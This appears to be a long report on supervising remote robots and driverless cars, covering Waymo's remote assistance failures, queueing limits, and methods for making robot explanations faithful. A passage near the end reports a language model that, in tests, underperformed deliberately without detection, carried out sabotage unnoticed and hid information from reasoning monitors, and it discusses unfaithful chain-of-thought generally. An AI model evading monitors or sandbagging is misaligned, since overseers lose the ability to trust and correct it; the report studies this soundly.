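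Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching roadworks with an unusual arrangement of cones. The car asks a human assistant which lane the cones are meant to close. The assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras beside a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and can rewind both. If a cone appears in the video but not in the 3D picture, the assistant can tell that the car has missed it.

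The assistant can answer the question, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. The car may reject this advice. In an example from Waymo's letter, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. According to the letter, advice arrives within seconds on average, and the car resolves most questions on its own before the assistant answers.

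Other companies use similar arrangements. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its assistants can only advise, and that a truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if it gets no reply. Tesla is an exception because its assistants can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's report on the replies. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help.

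This division of labour has the same gap as the third tunnel. If a car makes a mistake but its software registers no uncertainty, the car won't request help, and no assistant will be watching it. The companies can look for such mistakes in their logs afterwards, but that is too late to help the people on the road.

Oversight can also fail when the operator answers a good question wrongly. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a case in Austin, Texas. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car passed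 the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

The car had noticed the right thing and stopped. The mistake was in the diagnosis, and the car did not correct it, even though it could reject advice. Markey's office says the case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. One case shows that this safeguard can fail, but not how often. The office also asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence. The lack of one is a less promising explanation, since the assistants with foreign licences in Waymo's account work in the Philippines.

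How much weight a car should give an answer depends on what it already believes. Suppose, for illustration, that the car was 90% sure the signals were active, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", Bayes' rule gives the chance that the signals are active after all:

$$\frac{0.90\times0.05}{0.90\times0.05+0.10\times0.95}\approx 0.32$$

A chance of nearly one in three is far too high to justify driving past a school bus. A cautious design would keep the car where it was and ask again. It could also tell the assistant that the car had stopped because it had detected what were probably flashing lights and extended stop arms, so the assistant could check for them in the video. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant answered "No", so it is unknown whether this would have prevented the mistake.

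### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking and others stopped in the middle of junctions.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published by Waymo, explains that a car sometimes also asks an assistant to confirm that it should proceed. Waymo added these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. On one day its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the requests for confirmation came in a burst and the assistants fell behind.

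In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless passenger services in the state, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm the requests rose well above usual, and some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm. Over the whole period its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them in ordinary traffic rather than at dark signals. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or others had to retrieve it after the rest.

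*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. The agency warns that its records are incomplete and that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city had records of at least four.

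The assistants probably knew why the cars had stopped, because each request included the reason, but they lacked time. The ambulance crew and the dispatchers did not know whether the car in the way was waiting for an answer or had broken down, or how long it would stay there, and they had to phone the company to find out. At a city hearing described by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo apologised and said that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers to the hotline.

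Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a whole area as having no power so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes address the old system's poor handling of many separate requests with a single cause. Stanford CIS points to the related problem of some stalled cars blocking others. An assistant who helps one car at a time may free a car that then meets another stalled one, while someone looking at the whole street could see which car should move first.

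### One person, many robots

The power cut shows how quickly a small staff can run out of attention. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. An assistant who divided their attention equally among 43 cars would have about 1.4 seconds per minute for each. The actual number of cars per assistant is lower because not all the cars are on the road at once, but Waymo keeps it confidential.

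Answering only when a robot asks makes such ratios possible, but the waiting time rises steeply as the work increases. If $N$ robots each ask $r$ questions an hour and an answer takes $s$ seconds on average, the share of time that one operator spends answering is

$$\rho = \frac{N r s}{3600}$$

A standard result from queueing theory, which assumes that questions arrive at random and take varying times to answer, gives the average wait before the operator gets to a question as

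$$W = s\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

Suppose an operator has 40 robots that each ask one question an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The operator is busy a third of the time, and a question waits 15 seconds on average. If each robot asks 2.7 questions an hour, the operator is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is four and a half minutes. If a shared problem makes each robot ask six questions an hour, 240 arrive each hour and the operator can answer only 120. After an hour, a new question waits behind a backlog that will take another hour to clear.

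An operator may answer a robot's question faster if it comes with the robot's goal and belief, because otherwise the operator must first work out what the robot was doing. If that cut the average answer from 30 seconds to 15, the same operator could look after twice as many robots. And if 40 questions all include the reason "traffic light has no power", software or a supervisor can spot the common cause and answer them together.

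Waymo measures its assistants on both correctness and handling time, but answering faster can make their answers less accurate. Nothing published so far shows that haste caused the wrong answer in Austin, but a manager with a long queue will be tempted to ask for speed.

### Would better alarms be enough?

A sceptic might argue that operators don't need a robot's reasons if it rarely fails and an alarm sounds when it does. Some evidence supports this. Hancock and colleagues found that trust depends mostly on how well a robot performs. In the example of the 100 ascents, if engineers cut the number of faulty ascents from 10 to 1, an operator who never intervened would miss one fault, compared with 2 for an operator who had the useful report on the unimproved vehicle. After the power cut, Waymo's remedies were an alert for its staff and better information for its cars, not explanations for the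 assistants.

The experiment by Chiou and colleagues also suggests that people can work well with little more than an alarm. Participants guided a simulated robot through a disaster site and back five times, and could switch between steering it and letting it navigate. For ten of the 20 participants, the software could also switch modes. An alarm sounded at every switch, and a voice announced the new mode but not the reason. These participants' trust and understanding rose over the five runs. However, they had already had at least 20 minutes of training, which included a basic explanation of how the software decided to switch.

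Alarms become harder to use as the vehicle becomes more reliable, though. Suppose the improved vehicle has 10 faults in 1,000 ascents, and the alarm still catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of routine ascents. The alarm will sound 107 times, and only 8 of those alarms will be real. An operator who learns that about 12 out of 13 alarms are false may stop responding, unless each one comes with a reason that takes a few seconds to check. A better alarm would also help, but engineers can tune one only for faults they have thought of.

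The same experiment offers limited evidence that understanding matters separately from trust. In the group whose software could switch modes, participants who reported a better shared understanding with the robot switched modes themselves less often (correlation $-0.66$) and finished sooner (correlation $-0.72$). Their trust in the robot was not related to either, but trust scores averaged 4.7 out of 5, which left little room for a relationship to appear. Chiou and colleagues also checked 18 correlations in each of two groups of ten people. About two of those 36 would pass the usual test of significance by chance, and three did. Participants who were doing well may also have felt that they understood the robot, whether or not they did.

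The failures described here happened at different steps, and alarms would not have prevented all of them. In the third tunnel, the robot needed an alarm that could recognise a poor choice of route by comparing the route with the goal. In Austin, the car alerted an assistant, who still got the diagnosis wrong. During the power cut, the requests were clear but there were too few people to answer them, so fuller explanations would have helped little. A company deciding what to improve would need to know which step fails most often. Figures such as how often assistants intervene and how often they are wrong could show this, but the driverless-vehicle companies have declined to publish them.

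## How can a robot explain its decisions, and is the explanation true?

When an operator asks an underwater vehicle "why are you spiralling up?", software has to find a reason and put it into words. It can look up the goals and beliefs that led to the climb, or compare the vehicle's plan with the one the operator expected. It can also use an expert's account of how such vehicles behave, a simpler model that imitates the vehicle's decisions, or a language model that reads the logs. Any of these methods can produce the sentence "The vehicle is climbing to get a GPS fix", but some give the operator more reason to believe it than others.

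A faithful explanation gives the actual cause of a decision, while a plausible one gives a reason that would have justified it. On most missions the same explanation is both, because a vehicle that climbs, for example, usually does so for the expected reason. Operators are most likely to ask for an explanation when something unusual happens, which is also when a plausible one can be false.

### Explanations that only need to sound right

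In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) define AI rationalization as explaining a system's behaviour as if a human had performed it. They aim for plausible explanations and accept that these need not reflect how the system decided. They argue that people often lack access to their own reasons and make up plausible ones when pressed, yet listeners still learn something from these explanations.

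The researchers tried the idea on Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. Twelve people thought aloud as they played and gave reasons for 225 moves. From these, the researchers wrote rules for which remark suits which situation, and used the rules to train a neural network that turns moves into remarks. On three maps, the network's remarks matched the right rule 69% to 80% of the time. Always choosing the most common kind of remark would have been right 17% to 20% of the time.

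"Right" here means that a human player might have said the same thing. The network received the board before and after the move, and the move itself, but not the values that the game-playing program had given to its options, so it could not have reported why the program preferred one move to another. Ehsan and colleagues say that where people need more accurate explanations, these may have to supplement rationalizations. A follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), uses "rationale" for an after-the-fact explanation meant to sound like a person in the same situation.

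A rationale may be enough for someone watching a game, but an operator deciding whether to abort a mission needs to know the actual cause. "It is climbing to get a GPS fix" sounds just as reasonable when the vehicle is climbing because of a leak.

Engineers can test a robot's stated reason by changing only the condition it describes. If a vehicle's stated reason for climbing is that its position has become too uncertain, they can give a simulated vehicle an accurate position just before the climb. If it still climbs, it had another sufficient reason, although the uncertain position may also have been a reason.

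### Looking up the goals and beliefs

Some robots run software called a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which stores the robot's beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly. This makes the reason for an action easier to find. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a BDI agent as a set of possible states, the robot's current beliefs, its goals and a library of plan templates. When an event occurs, the software searches the library for a plan that fits. Sado and colleagues write that the usual way to explain such an agent's behavior is to log its beliefs, goals and actions, then select from the log when someone asks. The selection matters because much of the log won't help the person who asked.

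Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives an algorithm for it. The agent's plans form a tree, with the overall goal at the top, smaller goals below it and actions at the bottom. At some points in the tree the agent has to do everything on the branches below. At others it has to choose one branch, and each branch may have a condition. Suppose that an underwater vehicle about to survey an area must first correct its position, and has three options:

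- surface for a GPS fix, if the rules allow fixes on this leg
- match the seabed to a stored map, if a map is loaded
- carry on with its present estimate, if the likely error is under 20 metres

The rules allow a GPS fix, a map is loaded and the likely position error is 30 metres. To explain the climb, the algorithm first collects the goals above it in the tree, which are surveying the area and getting a GPS fix. It leaves out "correct the position", because a goal that only offers a choice is less informative than the option chosen. It then collects the belief that made the climb possible, that fixes are allowed here, and the belief that ruled out an alternative, that the error is over 20 metres. Finally, it adds what Winikoff calls a valuing, a preference for the chosen option over another that was available, in this case GPS over the seabed map. The full algorithm also lists conditions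 for the climb itself and for earlier actions.

The answer gets shorter if the operator asks why the vehicle is climbing instead of using the map, because the algorithm then leaves out whatever applies equally to both options, such as the goal of surveying the area. In Winikoff's own example, an agent that fetches coffee needs six items to explain why it took its own staff card, but only two to explain why it took that card instead of a colleague's. A test on 1,000 randomly generated trees confirmed that these contrastive answers were significantly shorter.

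An operator who doubts one of the beliefs will want to know where it came from. *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (2020) describes a robot that has not picked up a white block and can trace its belief that the block was obstructed to seeing a green can on it at the first step. The vehicle's software could similarly trace "the error is 30 metres" to the time since the last fix and the drift rate of its position estimate, and the operator could check both figures.

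A BDI agent chooses its plan by testing these same goals and conditions, so an answer that reports them correctly is almost certain to be faithful. Reported preferences are less reliable, because Winikoff's basic algorithm infers one whenever the agent left an available option unchosen. If the software takes the first suitable plan in its library, "it prefers GPS to the map" is a rationalization. The algorithm has a separate label for choices made in a fixed order, which avoids the problem as long as programmers apply it correctly. The belief behind an action may also be wrong, as in the rover's detour. If a neural network produced that belief from a sonar image, the log may contain only the network's conclusion.

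### Comparing the plan with the one the operator expected

An operator who asks why the vehicle is climbing often has an alternative in mind, such as starting the survey straight away. A robot that uses planning software can work out that alternative. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) describes a method in which the software adds the operator's suggestion to the problem as a constraint and plans again. It checks the hypothetical plan against the original model of the task, then lists the actions kept, removed and added, and the change in the plan's cost.

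Suppose the vehicle plans to spend 5 minutes climbing, getting a fix and diving, and then 40 minutes surveying, for a total of 45 minutes. The operator wants it to start the survey at once. The planner calculates that the vehicle would still need 5 minutes to get a fix afterwards, and then 15 minutes to repeat some of the survey lines because their positions were too uncertain, so the operator's plan would take 60 minutes.

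This tells the operator the drawback of the suggestion, but not why the vehicle would have to repeat the lines. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) acknowledges that placing two plans side by side ignores their causal structure, and reports that users wanted deeper explanations of the differences. It proposes stating what the forbidden action would have achieved and what has to achieve it instead. For the vehicle, the explanation would add that the survey requires accurate positions, which only a fix can supply.

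Sometimes the operator's alternative rests on a mistaken idea of the vehicle, for example that it can keep track of its position underwater for hours. The explanation may then need to correct the operator's model of the vehicle instead of comparing plans. Planning researchers call this correction model reconciliation. It may be enough to tell the operator that the position estimate drifts by 30 metres an hour. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) points out that the operator can also correct the planner's model. If the operator knows that this client doesn't need accurate positions, the planner's requirement should change.

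The comparison is true of the planner's model, but it may not describe how the planner reached its decision. Many planners stop at the first acceptable plan. The one on this vehicle may not have considered surveying first until the operator asked, in which case the 15 minutes justify the climb but are not why the planner chose it. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) presents contrastive explanation as simpler than a full causal analysis. That simplicity is appealing, but it also limits what the explanation can show. A correct justification may be enough for an operator deciding what to do next, but an engineer investigating why the planner chose badly needs to know how it reached the decision.

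### Asking an expert

The MIRIAM chat interface gives reasons that came from a human expert. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues had the expert watch videos of missions and explain why the vehicles behaved as they did, then turned the narration into a decision tree. The upper part of the tree holds brief reasons why a vehicle spirals upwards, such as to get a GPS fix or move to a safe depth. The lower part adds detail, for instance that a fix at the start of a survey improves the data.

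When the operator asks a question, MIRIAM checks the tree against the mission's current status and history, finds the reasons that could apply and gives each a confidence value. It reports values above 80% as high, from 40% to 80% as medium and below 40% as low. The researchers set these limits with the expert. A version that gives only one reason picks the one with the highest confidence and breaks ties with a ranking the expert recommended. The answer can become more definite when more data arrives from the vehicle, as it did in the exchange about the spiral.

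The system uses fixed templates to word its explanations because its customers, such as the military and energy companies, dislike the variation that comes with statistical language generation and already use standard phrases in their work. According to Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, informal feedback also suggested that phrases such as "it is likely" may reduce users' confidence in the system, which makes such phrases a poor fit for high-risk work. But operators should be less confident when the evidence is ambiguous, and removing the hedge would hide that ambiguity from them.

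Chiyah Garcia and colleagues describe the expert's narration as a rationalisation. It has a firmer basis than the remarks of the Frogger players, because the expert knows the vehicles and MIRIAM checks each reason against mission data. But the method doesn't compare the tree with the vehicle's software. The researchers see this distance from the low-level design as an advantage, because the explanations stay general and the method works with any autonomy software. However, if programmers change a rule, the tree will be out of date until someone revises it.

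The confidence values can also be misleading if the true reason is missing from the tree. Suppose a vehicle is climbing because of a leak, but the expert never mentioned leaks. MIRIAM could divide its confidence between a GPS fix and safe depth, rule out safe depth when the vehicle passes 5 metres, and then report a GPS fix with high confidence.

### Imitating the robot with a simpler model

Software can learn a readable model, called a surrogate model, from the robot's own decisions instead of from an expert. The Heriot-Watt University thesis *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents* combines this method with explanations written from templates and by language models. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* describes an early version, in which a program on shore receives the vehicle's state and finds the path through a learned decision tree that best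 matches that state. The program turns this path into a short record of the behaviour, its cause and the time, and then into a sentence.

In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023) tested how well such a tree imitates the software. They recorded ten simulated missions, which gave 5,056 examples. Each example paired one of six behaviours, such as surveying or avoiding an obstacle, with five facts about the vehicle's state, such as its current objective and whether it had found an obstacle. The tree predicted the right behaviour about 90% of the time. A neural network, which is harder to read, was no more accurate and took about six times as long to train.

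The researchers then ran a trial with two real surface vehicles on the Charles River in Boston. The tree was right on 99% of 1,331 examples. The trial left out holding position, one of the behaviours the tree had confused with others, so the result does not show that the method works better on real vehicles than in simulation.

Neither figure applies to the spiralling vehicle. The early version listed a GPS fix among its behaviours, but the six behaviours in the 2023 study did not include one, and the vehicles in the river were already at the surface. If the true behaviour is not on its list, a surrogate will always pick a wrong one.

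Gavriilidis and colleagues also give an example of a false explanation from the simulation. A vehicle had begun its survey, but the tree predicted a different behaviour because of a variable that described the vehicle's progress. The researchers suspect that several of the tree's errors arose because the software used an internal variable they had not recorded.

They also calculated Shapley values, which divide the gap between a model's average prediction and its prediction in one case among the facts it used. For the false explanation, the tree had used three facts, but the Shapley values assigned the whole gap to the current objective. The tree's explanation and the Shapley values both describe how the surrogate reached its prediction, so neither can show that the vehicle relied on a variable the surrogate never received.

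### When 95% agreement is not enough

The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of cases in which it predicts the same behaviour as the robot:

$$F=\frac{\text{cases in which surrogate and robot agree}}{\text{all cases}}$$

Suppose a vehicle makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them to climb. It climbs 90 times because it needs a GPS fix and 10 times because it has detected a leak. The surrogate has no information about leaks, so it attributes every climb to the need for a GPS fix.

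| What the vehicle decided | Cases | Surrogate agrees | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| To survey, travel or wait | 900 | 860 | 96% |
| To climb for a GPS fix | 90 | 90 | 100% |
| To climb because of a leak | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| All decisions | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The surrogate agrees with the vehicle 95% of the time but is wrong about every leak, so it is no more useful to the operator than a status report that always reads "routine". The simple average of the agreement rates for the three kinds of decision is 65%, which gives a better warning, but only if someone recorded leaks as a separate kind. If the test missions had no leaks, as the river trial had no position-holding, the fidelity would be 96% and the figures would not show that leaks had gone untested.

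A surrogate can agree with the robot every time and still give the wrong reason. If the position error always passes 20 metres just as the vehicle reaches the edge of the survey area, a tree that tests for the edge will predict every climb correctly, even though the software tests the error. At a site with stronger currents, the vehicle will climb before it reaches the edge, and the tree will not predict it. Engineers could discover this beforehand by changing the error and the location separately in simulation.

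Gavriilidis and colleagues also use the surrogate to answer "what if?" questions, such as what the vehicle would do if there were no obstacle. These questions need particular care because they may combine facts that never occurred together in the training missions.

### Letting a language model write the account

A language model can turn logs into fluent prose without a template for every event. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, built RONAR, a system that uses a robot's sensor and action records to narrate what it is doing. They collected data from a real robot to develop and test the system. People can use the narration to analyse a failure or help the robot recover. Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues, in *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, trained language models to write updates for operators of remote robots during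 a mission.

The main danger is that a language model will fill gaps in the log with guesses. If the log shows only a climb at the edge of the survey area, the model will most likely explain it as "surfacing for a GPS fix", whatever the actual cause. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that limiting the model to a structured description of the agent's behaviour greatly reduced invented explanations.

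*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) takes a similar approach with a robot that inspects drive cases alongside a person. Its software records the state of the tray, both partners' actions and the robot's inspection images, and organises these facts with an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations. A language model then writes explanations from the facts the software retrieves.

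*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) compared language models with a method that works out causes from a behaviour tree, a structure that many robots use to choose their next action. The language models were less accurate and formatted their answers inconsistently. They were also slower, with their fastest answer taking about as long as the causal method's slowest. The developers of the causal method ran the comparison, and newer language models might do better. However, the log may not contain the cause, and a more fluent model would not fix that.

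It is safer to have another method select the cause and use the language model only for the wording. Software can then check that every reading in the text matches the log. That check would catch an invented depth, but it would miss a sentence that wrongly gives a real depth reading as the reason for the climb.

### What the operator should hear

Finding the reasons for a robot's decision doesn't determine which ones to send to the operator. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, offers a three-level guide. It builds on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness and on the belief-desire-intention framework. The messages in the table are invented.

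| Level | What the operator learns | Message from the climbing vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | Climbing to get a GPS fix before the survey |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | Position error is 30 m and the limit is 20 m; fixes are allowed on this leg |
| 3 | Projected outcomes, chance of success and uncertainty | Surfacing in 80 seconds; survey should start in 5 minutes, or later if the first fix fails |

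In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues treat their levels as different aspects of transparency, so an operator can do without one of them. An operator with ten seconds to decide may need only the proposed action and its likely result. Adding levels gives the operator more to read, so Chen and colleagues recommend combining the information in simple graphical displays.

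The aim is calibrated trust, so Chen and colleagues expect a display that reveals an unreliable vehicle to lower the operator's trust in it.

The methods suit different levels. The log of a BDI agent can provide the information for the first two, and a planner can provide it for the third because it has already predicted the result of its plan. A surrogate that predicts only the present behaviour cannot provide the forecast that the third level needs.

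Operators can also check some levels more easily than others. If the vehicle fails to surface in 80 seconds, the operator will soon know that the level 3 message was wrong. A false statement about the vehicle's reasoning can go unnoticed for months if the vehicle usually behaves as the operator expects. Sending a projection with each reason gives the operator a chance to catch some of these errors. For example, a vehicle that surfaced for a GPS fix should dive again once it has one.

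### Robots that write before they act

All of this is harder when a robot has learned its behaviour from examples. *Self-Explainable Robots in Remote Environments* (Chiyah Garcia, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system for remote settings, in which a robot learned from demonstrations how to inspect an offshore platform and explained itself through images and text. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The network has no list of goals and rules to look up.

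Some of these models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, for example "the cup is left of the plate, so move left". The network may not use this text to choose its action, even though it looks like an explanation. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. In their example, a self-driving car writes that it is changing lanes because a fallen tree blocks the road. If this reasoning is faithful, the car should go straight on when someone removes the tree from the picture.

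The way these models work makes it easy for the text and the action to diverge. The model writes its text $z$ after seeing the camera image $o$, then chooses its action $a$ from both:

$$\pi(a,z\mid o)=\pi(z\mid o)\,\pi(a\mid z,o)$$

The model also uses the image in the last step, so it can choose an action from the image alone and write text that has no effect on that action. Under Foutter and colleagues' strict definition, the image may influence the action only through the text. If someone changes the written decision from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right, even though the image suggests otherwise. This standard may be too strict for a working robot, which needs the image to steer accurately even when the text specifies where to go.

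The researchers studied two versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving models, one from before and one from after a round of training that rewards good driving. An annotator compared the versions' written reasoning on 200 driving scenes. The later version often predicted better trajectories even when its reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. The researchers call the evidence for a link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, which is reasonable for a sample of 200 scenes.

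Foutter and colleagues then trained a driving model with an extra reward for reasoning that fits the scene, is internally consistent and matches the action. Their measure of faithfulness was 4% higher than with an existing method of aligning reasoning with actions, and 18% higher than with training only for accurate trajectories. On artificially edited scenes, their model was 1.6 times as responsive to the edits as a leading model. They acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it, because a model can write a consistent explanation and still compute its action some other way.

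Editing a robot's written reasoning gives more direct evidence, and the results are mixed. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, in simulation. Swapping an object's name in the instruction made the model fail more often. Replacing its written reasoning with the text it had produced for the correct instruction then recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate, so the text did influence the arm. But in an example from *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), the same model wrongly described the state of its grasp, and correcting both this claim and the intended action in the text hardly changed the arm's movements.

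One possible explanation is that the reasoning text matters most when the model can get the information it needs only from language. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* found that corrupting the text did the most damage in tasks where language alone determines the goal. The camera doesn't show which object the person wants, but it may show whether the gripper is holding something, so the model would rely less on the text for that. If this explanation is right, an operator could redirect the robot by editing its reasoning but might fail to correct its mistakes about its surroundings the same way.

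*Fast ECoT* (2025) measures this dependence by forcing the model to act after only some of its written reasoning steps and calculating how far that action is from the one it takes after all of them. A large difference suggests that the remaining steps mattered, but it could also mean that the interruption put the model in an unfamiliar situation. The measure therefore works best alongside tests that change the content of the steps.

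Even text that guides the action can turn out to be false. A model may write "pick up the cup", try to do so and knock the cup over. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" for this mismatch between the written plan and the outcome of the robot's actions, and proposes checking the two against each other while the robot is running. An operator therefore needs a report of what the robot achieved as well as what it meant to do.

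### What language-model agents add

Language models that carry out tasks on computers provide further evidence that written reasoning can leave out what drove a decision. According to Foutter and colleagues, early experiments that altered or cut short a model's reasoning found that a plausible account need not reflect its computation. Later work also found unfaithful reasoning in natural settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's more detailed model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes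 carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. But most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and the company found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

The finding that a model's written reasoning can differ from its computation carries over to robots. Vision-language-action models also produce their reasoning with a large neural network, and training that rewards only good actions leaves the text largely unconstrained. OpenAI's results on evasion carry over much less well, because they concern a model that was following instructions to hide something. They are not evidence that a robot arm omits facts to mislead its operator. They also don't apply to vehicles like those of Gavriilidis and colleagues, which use programmed rules that produce no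 written reasoning.

Written reasoning may also become less common. Fortune (2026) reports that several AI safety experts feared that OpenAI's use of looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly, would encourage other companies to build models whose reasoning people cannot read at all. Some robotics researchers are already moving away from written reasoning for practical reasons. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) is one of several recent papers in which a robot's intermediate reasoning consists of internal numbers instead of text.

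### Looking inside the network

If the text is unreliable or absent, researchers can examine the network's internal activity directly. They often start with a probe, a small model trained to recover a fact from that activity, such as which object the instruction refers to. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) used probes on vision-language-action models and could recover over 99% of the information that links the instruction to the scene. It concludes that the fault it was investigating arose later, where the network turns that information into movement. A network can therefore contain the right information while the robot does the wrong thing, and an operator who saw only the probe's reading would have no warning.

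Researchers can test whether the network uses a piece of information by changing that information and watching what the robot does. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, developed a way to alter a model's internal activity while the robot is running, without retraining the model. They tested it on OpenVLA in simulation and on π0 controlling a physical UR5 robot arm. Steering a real arm this way is stronger evidence of what causes the robot's behavior than anything the model writes about itself. But the evidence covers only the features they altered, and a complete explanation of one decision would need many more.

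This research is at an early stage. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) states that, as far as its authors know, no earlier work had systematically examined how these models respond internally to different changes in wording, or where in the action-producing part of the network those responses occur. It also cites a study of five such models, which found that the common shortcut of averaging internal activity over a whole input destroys information the robot needs to act.

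For a remote robot, the communication link is a further obstacle. Suppose a network has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers in each, stored at 16 bits per number. A snapshot of its activity at a single point in the input is about 2.1 million bits, which would take three and a half minutes to send over a 10-kilobit-per-second acoustic link. So the probe would have to run on the vehicle and send the operator only its conclusion.

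## Do explanations help operators?

A true explanation may make no difference to how well an operator supervises a robot. Some experiments have measured whether explanations improve people's understanding of a robot, others whether they change people's trust in it, and a few whether they help people and robots work better together. An explanation may succeed on one measure and fail on another. Researchers also use "explanation" to mean quite different things, from a single sentence before the robot starts to a display that updates continuously.

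### Understanding

In *Keep Me in the Loop*, Robb and colleagues tested whether MIRIAM helps people stay aware of what underwater vehicles are doing. People had better situation awareness with the chat window and the graphical display together than with the display alone, whatever their cognitive style (their habitual way of taking in information).

Besides giving reasons, though, the chat window reported faults and progress and let people set reminders. Looking back on the study in 2020, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues credited the benefit to updates and alerts. The study is therefore better evidence for telling operators what is happening than for explaining why.

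In the study in which 21 underwater-vehicle specialists watched mission videos, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues varied how many of the possible reasons MIRIAM's answers covered (completeness) and how much detail they gave about each reason (soundness). Both properties came from earlier research on software that recommends songs, which found that users understood the software best when explanations were both complete and sound. The vehicle specialists, however, gave the highest ratings to answers that listed several reasons briefly. The researchers suggest that the specialists already knew the details, so reading them was extra work for no benefit.

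In the second video, an operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up, then asks again after new data has changed the most likely reason. Participants who had read both reasons the first time were prepared for the change. To those who had read only one, the system seemed inconsistent, and their ratings suffered most.

Yet the same group's ratings of how well they understood the vehicles' workings rose over the three videos and ended higher than the other two groups' ratings. A different style might therefore have done best in a longer study. The videos always came in the same order, so the single-reason style may also have simply suited the last video, in which the operator asks why the vehicle is not visiting a target.

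The statistics make the differences look more certain than they are. Each person rated three videos, and the analysis appears to treat the 63 ratings as coming from 63 people. The reported test statistic for the two understanding questions combined is 17.8. Three groups of seven people could produce a value that high only if the groups' scores hardly overlapped, but the averages (5.3, 5.0 and 5.9 out of 7) are too close together for that, given how much individual scores varied.

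The 2020 paper reports that these explanations "marginally improved" operators' mental models. The study cannot show this, because every participant received explanations and the ratings before and after measured different things. Participants first rated how well they understood such vehicles, and after each video they rated how much the explanations had helped.

Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, checked whether people's understanding was correct. They recruited 238 people online and showed them videos of a simulated inspection robot driving around a petrol station. Two practice videos showed successful missions, and five showed failures. After each video, participants chose what had happened from a list and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read the robot's explanation and answered again.

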